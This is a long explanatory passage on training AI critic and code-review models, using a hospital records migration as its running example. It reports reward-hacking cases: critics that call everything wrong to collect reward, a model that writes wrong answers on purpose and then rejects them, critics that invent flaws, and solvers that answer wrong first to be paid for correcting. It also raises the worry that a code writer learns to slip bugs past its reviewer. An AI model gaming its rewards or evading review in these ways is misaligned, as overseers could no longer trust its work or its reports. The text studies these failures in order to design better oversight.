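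The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% leaves out answers in which the critic found nothing. If the critic claimed a problem in half of the answers, people confirmed a serious problem in 12% of all answers. If it claimed one in a quarter of them, the figure is 6%, the same as for a second opinion. The critic would still save time even then, since a person checking 100 flagged answers would find 24 serious problems instead of 6. But some raters may have marked an answer down because the critique persuaded them of a problem that wasn't there. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made mistakes after seeing invented problems.

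Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized version of CriticGPT did not significantly help people judge the hardest programs. The researchers gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. The model that wrote the solutions had needed many attempts to find a correct one, and the researchers suspected that a single critique was too little effort by comparison. This result matters for plans because reviewers usually can't test them by running them.

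Most of the programs were short, and every comment was attached to a quoted passage. That format works better for criticizing a faulty line than for pointing out an omission. The hospital plan contains no passage about the emergency department's database, so a critic like CriticGPT would have nothing obvious to quote. OpenAI also noted that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, and that it had not studied such cases.

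### OpenAI's code reviewer of 2025

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described a reviewer that handles much larger programs. OpenAI trained it as part of Codex, its line of programming models, to comment on changes that developers propose to a shared program. The researchers wrote that CriticGPT had influenced their methods but was unsuitable for practical use.

Most earlier reviewers saw only the lines a developer wanted to change, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. GPT-5 found many important problems this way but also raised many false alarms, often because it couldn't see how the change affected the rest of the program. When the team let GPT-5 read the whole code base and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further. Access to more information improved both precision and recall, whereas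 the search bonus only traded one against the other. In the hospital, a critic that can query a test copy of the new system can check whether allergy notes carry over instead of guessing from the plan.

OpenAI put precision ahead of recall but left the balance adjustable. A developer can ask for only the most certain and serious problems or for everything the model can find, and a project can keep its preferences in a file that the reviewer reads. These instructions adjust the balance, as CriticGPT's bonus did. They need testing, because asking for more careful work can make reviews worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three kinds of instructions and warns that elaborate ones can make a model criticise correct code more often.

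By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change inside the company. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people.

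OpenAI considered the last two figures similar enough to suggest that oversight was not weakening much. The gap could mean that the reviewer makes worse comments on AI-written code, or that people are less willing to fix code they didn't write. Another test gives some reason for concern, because when OpenAI reduced the computation available to the reviewer, its ability to find known bugs declined faster in AI-written code than in code by people. The reviewer and the code writer also share an underlying model, so they may have the same blind spots, and training could teach the writer to produce bugs that the reviewer misses. OpenAI has no direct way to measure this and relies on comparisons like the one between 46% and 53%.

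A code change after a comment doesn't prove that the flaw was material. A developer may fix a typo because it takes five seconds, or ignore a serious warning because it looks wrong. In a talk published in November 2025, Trębacz described several comments on her own old code that she first thought were mistaken. She found that the reviewer was right only after an hour of investigation. The very experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to judge the comments also found it hard when they hadn't written the code.

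The team's main warning is that developers may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz said that OpenAI was already starting to see this. A precise reviewer may encourage the habit, because developers who rarely see it raise a false alarm can forget that it also misses problems. The team reported that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, but gave no numbers.

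### Critics for training and critics for people

OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code, and it accepts far more false alarms from them than from the reviewer it gives to developers. To see why, suppose a model in training writes 1,000 programs, 100 of which contain a serious bug, and a lab can choose between two critics.

| | Sensitive critic | Cautious critic |
|---|---|---|
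| Buggy programs flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 50 |
| Sound programs flagged, out of 900 | 270 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 26% | 85% |
| Time for people to check every flag, at half an hour each | 183 hours | 30 hours |
| Share of unflagged programs with a bug | 0.8% | 5.3% |

In training, nobody reads the flags. If the laboratory rewards every unflagged program, it rewards 5 buggy programs with the sensitive critic and 50 with the cautious one. Using the sensitive critic also denies a reward to 270 sound programs, but the model can write more. For developers, the middle rows matter most, because about three out of four warnings from the sensitive critic would waste their time.

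During training, the laboratory can give the critic extra information about the task, so the critic can check exactly whether the program follows the instructions. But a critic that reviews real projects often has to guess what the developer intended, and a wrong guess produces a false alarm.

False alarms in training do little harm only if they are more or less random. If the critic always objects to a particular sound way of writing code, the model learns to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that optimising a model too heavily for its checker's approval may make its work overly cautious or stylised. McAleese and colleagues similarly worried that CriticGPT's critiques could introduce consistent biases into the ratings. CriticGPT's output was meant for training, but people had to read it first, so its false alarms also took up their time.

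A laboratory that trains a model to write hospital plans could use a sensitive critic, but the IT manager who reviews the finished plan would usually need a more precise one. The precise critic would miss more flaws, so using it in training would reward many flawed plans, while the sensitive critic would swamp the manager with false alarms.

### Code reviewers in 2026

Newer reviewers try to become more precise by checking their own findings. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a system in which several AI agents search a proposed change at the same time, verify the bugs they find to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. After Anthropic adopted the system, the share of its changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Its engineers marked fewer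 than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this probably understates the false alarms, since a busy engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

Cursor reports that its reviewer, Bugbot, became more precise while flagging more bugs. Developers fixed 52% of its findings in July 2025 and over 70% in January 2026, while the average number of bugs it flagged per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, later reported that developers fixed 78% of Bugbot's findings, compared with 45% for OpenAI's Codex.

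Two other studies used different definitions and found a smaller gap. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 AI comments on 341 open-source projects and counted the discussions marked as resolved. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to judge whether developers had acted on each comment, across more than 500,000 reviewed changes.

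| Source | What counts as success | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code | 52.7% | not measured |
| Zhao | An AI judge found that the author had addressed the comment before the change went in | 45.1% | 78.1% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% | 67.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | An AI judge matched the comment to a later action, counting only changes with human activity after the review | 66.1% | 68.6% |

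Cursor leads Codex by 33 percentage points in a comparison by Cursor's own company, but by less than 3 in CodeReviewBench. Part of the difference comes from changes that showed no human activity after the AI review. More than half of the changes in CodeReviewBench were like this, so nobody can tell whether the comments on them were bad or unread. CodeReviewBench leaves these changes out, which raises every tool's score. Its creators also have a stake in the results, since most work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

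Zhao treats every comment that didn't lead to a fix as a false alarm, which Cynthia and colleagues show is too harsh. They read 470 discussions of unresolved comments in which a developer had replied. In 112 the code was intentional, and in 67 the comment was wrong. In another 25 the developer postponed the fix, and in 114 the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. About 93% of unresolved comments got no reply, so the sample leaves them out.

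CodeReviewBench also had experts judge 150 AI comments without seeing the developers' responses, and they found that 61% of the comments identified real issues. Tools that the experts rated higher also tended to score higher on the automatic measure, with a correlation of about 0.69 across 11 tools.

Cubic had the highest precision, at 75.5%, and CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 49.9%. Recall here is the share of problems developers fixed after the review that the tool had pointed out, so even CodeRabbit missed about half of them. Codex ranked fifth for precision but outside the top five for recall, while Claude ranked fifth for recall, at 46.0%, but outside the top five for precision. Recall fell steeply on large changes, and a score that combines precision and recall was nearly 28 points lower on changes of at least 1,000 lines than on those of 50 lines or fewer. Long plans may also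 be harder for critics.

Precision may also matter less to developers than OpenAI assumed. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most frequent problem with AI review was incomplete comments, which 54% of respondents encountered at least half the time.

### Other sources of human judgement

Critics can now be trained on the judgement of people other than paid raters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares the points in a model's critique with those in a human critique of the same answer. One version first removes the person's minor points so that the model isn't rewarded for matching a nitpick. But it also gets no reward for finding a real flaw that the person missed. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead extracts general criteria from human critiques and applies them to examples where people gave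 only a final verdict. It improved results on seven benchmarks.

Developers also judge a comment when they act on it or ignore it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a critic could learn from these decisions by training a small open model on pairs of comments, one that developers had acted on and one that they had ignored. The model scored 6 to 9 points higher than a copy trained with the labels swapped. When it saw the whole change, it also beat the untrained model by 3.3 points. Developers respond too slowly to supply a reward during training, so a laboratory would need another model to predict their response, as OpenAI did for its contractors' ratings.

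Rewarding a critic for acceptance alone could bring back the nitpicks. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, Copilot, Microsoft's AI programming tool, had the highest share of resolved comments, at 73%. But about 20% of its resolved comments concerned documentation and only 18% concerned faulty or missing functions, compared with 89% of Codex's. Comments that included a ready-made fix were the most likely to be resolved. A critic trained this way would have the same reason to proofread the hospital plan as one rewarded for each accepted finding.

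## Training critique models on checkable outcomes

For some tasks, a laboratory can reward a critic without asking anyone to rate its comments. For example, one model, the solver, attempts a maths problem with a known answer, and the critic reviews the attempt. A program compares the solver's answer with the known one and uses the result to calculate the critic's reward.

Someone still has to write the answer key, but nobody has to judge each critique, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT. The hospital plan has no answer key before the move happens, so researchers have tested these rewards mostly on maths and science questions. They have tried rewarding the critic for a correct verdict, a revision that works, each kind of change to the answer, and sound reasoning.

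### Paying for the right verdict

In the simplest scheme, the critic reads an answer and declares it right or wrong:

reward = 1 if the verdict matches the answer key, and 0 if it doesn't

Rewarding a critic with one point for each correct verdict teaches it to tell right answers from wrong ones, but this reward is easy to game when most answers are wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are wrong. A critic that calls every answer wrong earns 80 points. A critic that catches 56 of the 80 wrong answers and approves 18 of the 20 right ones is far more useful, but it earns only 74.

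Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, ran into this imbalance when they trained small models to solve maths problems and criticise the solutions. One of the two remedies they tried divides the reward for a correct verdict by the share of answers that are right, if the answer is right, or wrong, if it is wrong. With their base reward of 0.35, approving a right answer in the example would earn 0.35/0.2, or 1.75, and rejecting a wrong one would earn about 0.44. The critic that calls everything wrong would then earn 35 in total, and the useful critic would earn 56.

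The other remedy balances the examples by keeping one right attempt and one wrong one for each question and dropping questions on which every attempt had the same result. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the critic's verdicts were right 74.9% of the time with no remedy, 77.4% with the adjusted reward and 78.6% with balanced examples. Calling every answer wrong would have scored 50%, so even the critic with no remedy had learned something.

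The reward can also set how suspicious the critic is. If rejecting a wrong answer earns 0.8 and approving a right one earns 0.6, the critic gains by rejecting any answer that has more than a 43% chance of being wrong (0.6/1.4). When Yang and colleagues used these rewards, the answers the critic approved were right more often, but it approved fewer of the right ones. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

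A critic can also err by approving nearly everything. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a small model comments on each step of its own solution as it works. After learning from example critiques by GPT-5, it approved 98.8% of its right answers but recognised only 11.4% of its wrong ones. After further training that rewarded both right answers and right verdicts, it approved 89.8% of its right answers and recognised 42.6% of its wrong ones.

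A model can cheat more thoroughly when it also writes the answers it criticises. Yang and colleagues tried rewarding such a model only for its critiques, and it seemed to learn to write wrong answers on purpose and then call them all wrong. Using a fixed set of answers avoided this, and so did rewarding the model for right answers as well. A laboratory that trains one model to write plans and criticise them would need a similar safeguard.

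### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A critic that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time. Yang and colleagues note that a solver rarely reaches the right answer through faulty steps, but a critic often reaches the right verdict that way. The reward is the same whether or not the critic's reasoning is sound. A critic that rejects the hospital plan because it lacks a backup would earn the full reward, even though step 9 is a backup and the critic never mentions the drug allergies. Most long plans probably contain some flaw, so "this plan is flawed" is usually a safe guess that gives the reviewer very little information.

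*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Experts with doctoral-level training marked 888 proofs that AI models had written for university maths problems, noting where each invalid proof went wrong. Other models then judged the same proofs. Another model compared each judgement with the experts' notes, and human checkers agreed with its comparisons 96.7% of the time.

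| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected an invalid proof, its reasons were wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. Across the eleven models in the study, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if its reasons were also correct. The problem extends beyond small research models, although newer systems now exist.

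### Paying for a revision that works

The solver can read the critique and revise its answer, and a program can then check the revision instead of the critic's verdict. The critic earns a reward if the revision is right. This encourages critiques that explain the flaw, since "this is wrong" may not help the solver much.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics on school maths problems with three versions of this reward, while keeping the solver fixed.

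| What happens to the answer | Pay for a right revision | Pay for the difference | Pay mostly for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, and stays right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, and stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these rewards produced a good critic. Critics trained with either of the first two became too conservative. They stopped the solver from spoiling right answers but did little to fix wrong ones. Critics rewarded mostly for corrections became too aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but also spoiling more right ones. As training went on, each critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

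The formulas may explain why. Whether the reward is for a right revision or for the difference, the critic gains 1 when the solver fixes a wrong answer and loses 1 when it spoils a right one. If the reward is mostly for corrections, the critic still gains 1 for a fix but loses only 0.2 for a spoiled answer. Suppose that urging the solver to change its answer is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Under the first two rewards, the critic should then urge a change only if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being wrong, while under the third the threshold is about 17%.

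Without a critic, a solver of the size they used got 34% of these problems wrong. A critic that cannot tell which answers are wrong therefore does best by leaving every answer alone under the first two rewards and objecting to every answer under the third, which fits what happened. Xi and colleagues offer the related explanation that all three rewards depend on the solver's answers and none directly rewards the critic for telling right from wrong.

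### Teaching judgement before advice

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns only the verdict reward, so it learns to judge. In the second, the reward is

1 if the revision is right + 0.2 if the verdict is right

along with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. The penalty and the 0.2 keep the critic from forgetting how to judge while it learns to give useful advice.

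The researchers compared the result with CTRL, an earlier method that uses only the outcome of revisions. The table gives results for the larger of their two main models. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K school word problems, and AQuA multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Test | Right answers, no critic | Right answers, CTRL | Right answers, Critique-RL | Right verdicts, CTRL | Right verdicts, Critique-RL |
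|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 78.1% |

The critic judged answers much better than CTRL's critic did, but the gains in right answers were smaller, and almost zero on AQuA. On two tests unlike the training problems, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% on one and from 19.4% to 21.4% on the other. The critic needs no answer key after training, so all these gains come from its own judgement.

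A critic takes extra computation, which the solver could instead use to attempt the problem more times and choose its most common answer. Xi and colleagues found that a round of answer, critique and revision made better use of computation than three separate attempts.

Further tests on the smaller model suggest that each part of the training helps a little. Skipping the first stage lowered scores by 1.0 percentage point on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. Keeping the first stage but removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second lowered them by 1.3 and 3.2. Critics from every method did better when a program checked the answer and gave them the result, so judging answers was still a weakness even after training designed to improve it.

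### Credit for vague advice

If a critique only tells the solver to check its work, the solver may still find its own mistake, and the critic then earns the full reward for a remark that would apply to any answer. In the hospital example, "review how the plan handles patient records" would earn full credit if the planning model then noticed the missing allergy notes itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) addresses this by keeping a critique for training only if the revised answer is right and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

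Yang and colleagues use revisions to improve the verdict reward. Their critic gets 0.7 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the solver's revised answer is correct. The bonus is 0.7 if the critic judged the original answer wrong and 0.1 if the critic judged it correct. Adding the bonus improved both the critic's verdicts and the solver's answers, even with only one revision per critique.

But the bonus weakens the critic's incentive to avoid false alarms. Suppose the critic rejects a right answer and the solver ignores the objection. The critic earns nothing for its verdict, but it still collects 0.7 because the "revised" answer is right. Approving the answer would have earned it 0.8. Without the bonus, rejecting the answer would have earned 0 and approving it 0.7. The better the solver is at ignoring bad advice, the less the critic loses by giving it. Applying the bonus only to answers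 that were wrong to begin with could avoid most of this problem.

### Putting a price on each kind of change

Pay for a right final answer treats a spoiled answer and an uncorrected one alike. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each its own price:

- +1 for a wrong answer put right
- +0.6 for a right answer kept
- −1 for a right answer spoiled
- −0.1 for a wrong answer left wrong

The method trains the solver to recognize when criticism should change its answer. The solver receives stock criticism that opposes its answer, supports it or asks the solver to check it. The same rewards could be given to a separate critic for its effect on a solver.

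Take three critics that each review 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. One stays silent, one meddles and one is careful.

| | Silent | Meddling | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers put right | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Right answers at the end | 50 | 60 | 73 |
| Critique-RL's pay mostly for corrections | 10 | 36 | 34.6 |
| ReCrit's prices | 25 | 26 | 49.3 |

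The meddling critic gets 30 points for its fixes and 18 for the 30 right answers that survive. It loses 20 for the right answers it spoiled and 2 for the 20 wrong answers that remain, for a total of 26. The silent critic gets 30 for the right answers and loses 5 for the wrong ones, for a total of 25. The meddling critic is clearly better on plain accuracy, with 60 right answers to 50. The reward based mostly on corrections even ranks it above the careful critic.

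In ReCrit, fixing an answer raises the critic's score by 1.1, from −0.1 to 1, and spoiling one lowers it by 1.6, from 0.6 to −1. The critic therefore needs about three fixes to make up for two spoiled answers. A laboratory could choose other scores. For a hospital plan, it might set a larger penalty for breaking a sound step, since nobody may think to check that step again.

ReCrit tested two small models on questions about chemistry, biomedicine and earth science. For the larger model, average accuracy after criticism rose from 45.4% to 55.6%. Rewarding only the final answer left accuracy at 45.0%. Counting the four changes separately raised it to 50.1%, and adjusting how much each change counted and concentrating the training on the second answer raised it to 53.0%. Adding another model to choose the final answer brought accuracy to 55.6%, but also raised the share of questions where a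 correct answer was spoiled from 1.7% to 4.6%.

With the chosen penalty of 0.1 for leaving an answer wrong, the solver corrected its answer on 5.1% of questions, compared with 3.5% without the penalty. At 0.4, it corrected fewer answers and changed more correct answers to wrong ones, presumably because changing an answer at random had become worth the risk.

Under these rewards, correcting a wrong answer earns more than being right from the start, so a solver could gain by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. ReCrit applies the training mainly to the second answer, which removes most of that incentive. The larger model's first answers were no less accurate than before. The smaller model's were less accurate in all three subjects, by at most 3 points, which could be chance.

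*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a separate critic in the task of deciding whether a picture and caption are sarcastic. The critic earns 1 when its advice leads the solver to correct a wrong answer, loses 1 when the advice leads the solver to change a right answer to a wrong one, and earns 0 otherwise. It also scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 and earns a reward if the score fits the answer key. But the task has only two possible answers, so the critic can fix any wrong answer just by persuading the solver to switch. A successful revision here adds little evidence that the critic's reasons were sound.

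### Paying for sound reasons

To stop critics from inventing flaws, someone or something has to check the flaws they report. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek built this step into the training of a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. A proof has no final number that a program can compare, so human experts first graded a sample of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal ones, and these grades served as the answer key.

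The critic lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives its own grade. At first its reward was

1 − the gap between its grade and the expert's

so a critic that graded a hopeless proof 0 earned full marks, even if every problem it listed was imaginary. DeepSeek's researchers saw this loophole and trained a second checker to read the critique itself. Experts graded a set of critiques on whether the listed problems existed and justified the grade, and the second checker learned to predict those grades. The critic's reward became

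(1 − the gap between the grades) × the second checker's grade

and it was zero if the critique didn't follow the required format. Multiplying means that the critic needs both parts. If it gives a hopeless proof the right grade but the second checker finds its reasons baseless, it earns 1 × 0 = 0. A critic with sound reasons that grades the same proof 0.5 earns 0.5.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the second checker assigned those quality scores, and the critic had been trained to score well with it, so some of the gain may come from the critic learning to produce critiques that the second checker scores highly. Ratings from experts would have shown how much of it did.

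The second checker also doesn't require a complete list of flaws. One fatal error justifies a grade of 0, so a critic can earn the full reward by reporting only that error. For the hospital plan, a critic could report the missing rollback and leave out the allergies, the merged records and the emergency database. That might be enough to reject the plan, but the IT manager would want to know all four flaws before asking for a new plan.

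DeepSeek used the trained critic to reward a model for writing proofs, and the model also had to review its own proofs. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the review for 24%. A model that wrote a hopeless proof and honestly explained why it failed could score 0.24, while one that called the same proof perfect scored 0. A correct proof with an accurate review scored 1, so the model gained nothing by failing on purpose. A planning model trained in the same way would have an incentive to list the known weaknesses in its plan.

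The experts became less necessary as training went on. In the last two rounds, all the new grades came from repeated critiques confirmed by the second checker. DeepSeek reports that these grades agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figure.

### Rewarding a fuller list

*EnGRICH* scores completeness as well. A model drafts the key points that a good critique should cover, and another marks each one as covered correctly, missing or misstated. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are misstated, the score is

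2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If the key points for the hospital plan are its four material flaws, a critic that describes three correctly and omits the fourth scores 6/7, or 0.86. A critic that describes two correctly, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or 0.57. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it.

The critic gets this score only if its verdict is also right, because the researchers worried that rewarding good reasons behind a wrong verdict would invite gaming. The formula counts only points on the list, so a critic that adds ten invented flaws to the three real ones still scores 0.86, although the reviewer would have thirteen findings to check. DeepSeek's second checker reads the whole critique and could mark it down for the invented flaws, so combining the two methods would cover more than either alone.

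Kong and colleagues tested more directly whether checking reasons helps by training the same model twice. They rewarded one version for correct verdicts and the other for verdicts and reasons that matched the experts' notes. The second version rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. Better reasons therefore seem to lead to better verdicts, but the test had only 94 proofs, and a handful of them would account for the difference.

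### Errors in the checker

Models that check reasoning make mistakes too. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, most of these models lean towards accepting what they read, though some reject many correct answers. Some are easy to fool. In one study, a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made an older model, Llama-3-70B, accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. In another, researchers trained a solver against a model that scored its reasoning. When they reworded the solver's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, because much of what the solver had learned was a style of writing.

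Adding checkers helps less than it appears to. The review reports that nine leading models, used as judges, make such similar errors that they count as only about two independent votes. Even if all nine agree that the hospital plan has no backup, the IT manager should still read step 9 to check.

Kong and colleagues' own system shows the same pattern. It runs one checker eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs do. A single run rejected 77% of invalid proofs, and all eight together rejected 85%. If the runs had made independent errors, the eight together would have rejected nearly all invalid proofs, but also about 81% of valid ones. They rejected about 21% of valid proofs, hardly more than a single run did. Most of the checker's errors, on both valid and invalid proofs, recurred in every run.

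### False alarms from strict critics

In Kong and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated steps that mathematicians routinely omit, equivalent ways of stating a result and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. The weaker model they examined in the same detail wrongly rejected only 17 valid proofs, but it accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5.

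To help with this, the experts' notes separated fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones that a small correction would fix. The notes also covered the entire proof instead of stopping at the first error, because the first error is often trivial and the real failure comes later. A critic trained only on first errors would learn to report the misnumbered step 14, not the missing rollback.

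Training on difficult examples can make a critic too strict, since most difficult proofs contain errors. When the researchers added more of them, their checker rejected 79.8% of invalid proofs, up from 72.1%, but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones, down from 66.1%. They then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, which supplied about 1,200 valid proofs. With these, the checker accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and still rejected 77.0% of invalid ones.

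The repaired proofs closely resemble the flawed ones, so the critic can't succeed by judging a proof on its general appearance. A laboratory could do the same with plans by correcting the four material flaws in the hospital plan, leaving two steps numbered 14, and rewarding the critic for approving the result.

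## Telling real flaws in a plan before it is carried out

Kong and colleagues could reward a checker for approving a repaired proof because experts had already marked the errors in the original. Nobody can mark the hospital plan that way before the move. A reviewer can run a program or follow a proof line by line, but a critic who says that patients' drug allergies will not carry over is making a forecast. If the IT manager rewrites the step and the allergies carry over, nobody learns whether the original plan would have lost them. If the manager ignores the critic and the critic was right, the hospital finds out when a doctor opens a record and the allergy is missing.

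When nobody knows the right answer, a payer tends to reward whatever convinces the reviewer. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, expect almost any incentive in that situation to favour "the answer that sounds plausible to human supervisors". The hospital has four ways to do better. It can ask the critic to make the failure happen in a test, plant flaws of its own, let the planning model answer the critic in front of a judge, or delay payment until after the move.

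### Puzzles that come with an answer key

Most experiments on critics of plans use puzzles where a program can check a plan against the rules. In Blocksworld, a mechanical hand rearranges stacks of blocks and can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A program called VAL goes through a plan one action at a time, checking that the rules allow each action and tracking where the blocks are, then compares the final arrangement with the goal.

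In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 of these puzzles and check its own work. GPT-4 revised each plan until it approved one or had tried 15 times, and VAL then judged the last version. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 check 500 plans for Blocksworld and 500 for Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the actions so their names no longer hint at the rules. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked two later models whether plans from PlanBench, a public set of such puzzles, were valid. The error rates for those two models were calculated from the published precision and recall.

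| Source | Model | Puzzles | Invalid plans approved | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues | GPT-4 | Blocksworld, last version only | 38 of 45 (84%) | 1 of 55 (2%) |
| Stechly and colleagues | GPT-4 | Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| Stechly and colleagues | GPT-4 | Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |
| Ramani and colleagues | GPT-4o | PlanBench | About 3% | About 32% |
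| Ramani and colleagues | GPT-5 | PlanBench | Under 1% | Under 1% |

GPT-4 approved 84% of the invalid Blocksworld plans in 2023 and 19% in 2024. The repeated attempts probably explain much of the gap. A checker that wrongly approves 19% of invalid plans will approve at least one out of 15 about 95% of the time, and the loop stops at the first approval. A planning model that can resubmit until the critic approves will therefore get bad plans past a fairly good critic. The hospital could limit the number of versions or use a different critic for the last one.

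In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost every plan, valid or not. It was still right about 80% of the time because most of the plans were invalid.

GPT-5 rarely accepted a flawed plan or rejected a sound one, even on a low reasoning setting. PlanBench had been public for about two years by then, so the model may have trained on similar puzzles. It also had to give only a verdict, not reasons.

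Better instructions helped older models too. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check and revise its own plans. When they simply asked it to verify the plan, the share of correct plans rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. When they supplied the rules and told it to look up each action's conditions, check them and write down the resulting state, the share rose from 55.7% to 79.5%. With worked examples and a majority vote of five checks, it reached 84.6%. Most of the remaining errors were invalid plans that the model had approved. A critic of the hospital plan could likewise write down which system holds which records after every step.

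Noticing that no plan could work seems to be harder. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks described in ordinary language, with the formal rules hidden. Ten tasks had no solution. The models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts, though they almost never called a solvable task impossible. When the models had to act step by step, adding a critic did no better than a simple loop of reasoning and acting. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and old by 2026, so newer models may do better. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a move that cannot finish in one night at the speed the network allows. A critic who checks the plan step by step could find every step in order and never point out that the move will not finish in time.

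VAL can check Blocksworld plans because somebody wrote down every rule of Blocksworld. Bohnet and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a perfect checker for most planning tasks of interest. Nobody has written down that the hospital's emergency department keeps its own database, so a program like VAL would approve a plan that leaves that database out.

### Making the failure happen in a test

The hospital can still test parts of the plan. The critic runs the step it doubts on test copies of both systems, using invented patient records, and has to produce a failure that the IT manager can repeat. The hospital pays the critic once the manager has repeated the failure, which can happen weeks before the move.

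| Material flaw | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies in free-text notes | Copy 20 invented records and look up the allergies | The new system shows none |
| Records merged by name and date of birth | Copy two invented patients who share both | One record comes out |
| No way back | Switch off the old test system, make the new one fail and follow the plan | The plan has no next step |
| Emergency department's database left out | Run the whole plan | Everything passes, unless someone thought to copy that database |

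Testing would probably not reveal the missing database, because whoever builds the test copy is likely to work from the plan's own list of systems. A critic could show the omission another way, for instance by sending the manager a screenshot of the database in use, but the critic would have to know where to look.

The rollback test proves that staff would be stuck if the new system failed on the night, but it doesn't measure how likely a failure is. The manager needs to know both to decide whether the flaw is material. The bounty programs had a similar problem with reproducers, which proved that a bug existed but not that it mattered.

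In mathematics, a counterexample is an especially easy demonstration to check. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pure mathematics paper whose main theorem rested on a false claim. Gemini accepted the claim when it read the paper in a single call. Google's tool, which runs the same model many times over different parts of a paper, constructed a specific case in which the claim fails. Anyone able to check that case can confirm the flaw without trusting the tool. The two invented patients with the same name and date of birth likewise let a reader confirm the flaw in the hospital plan.

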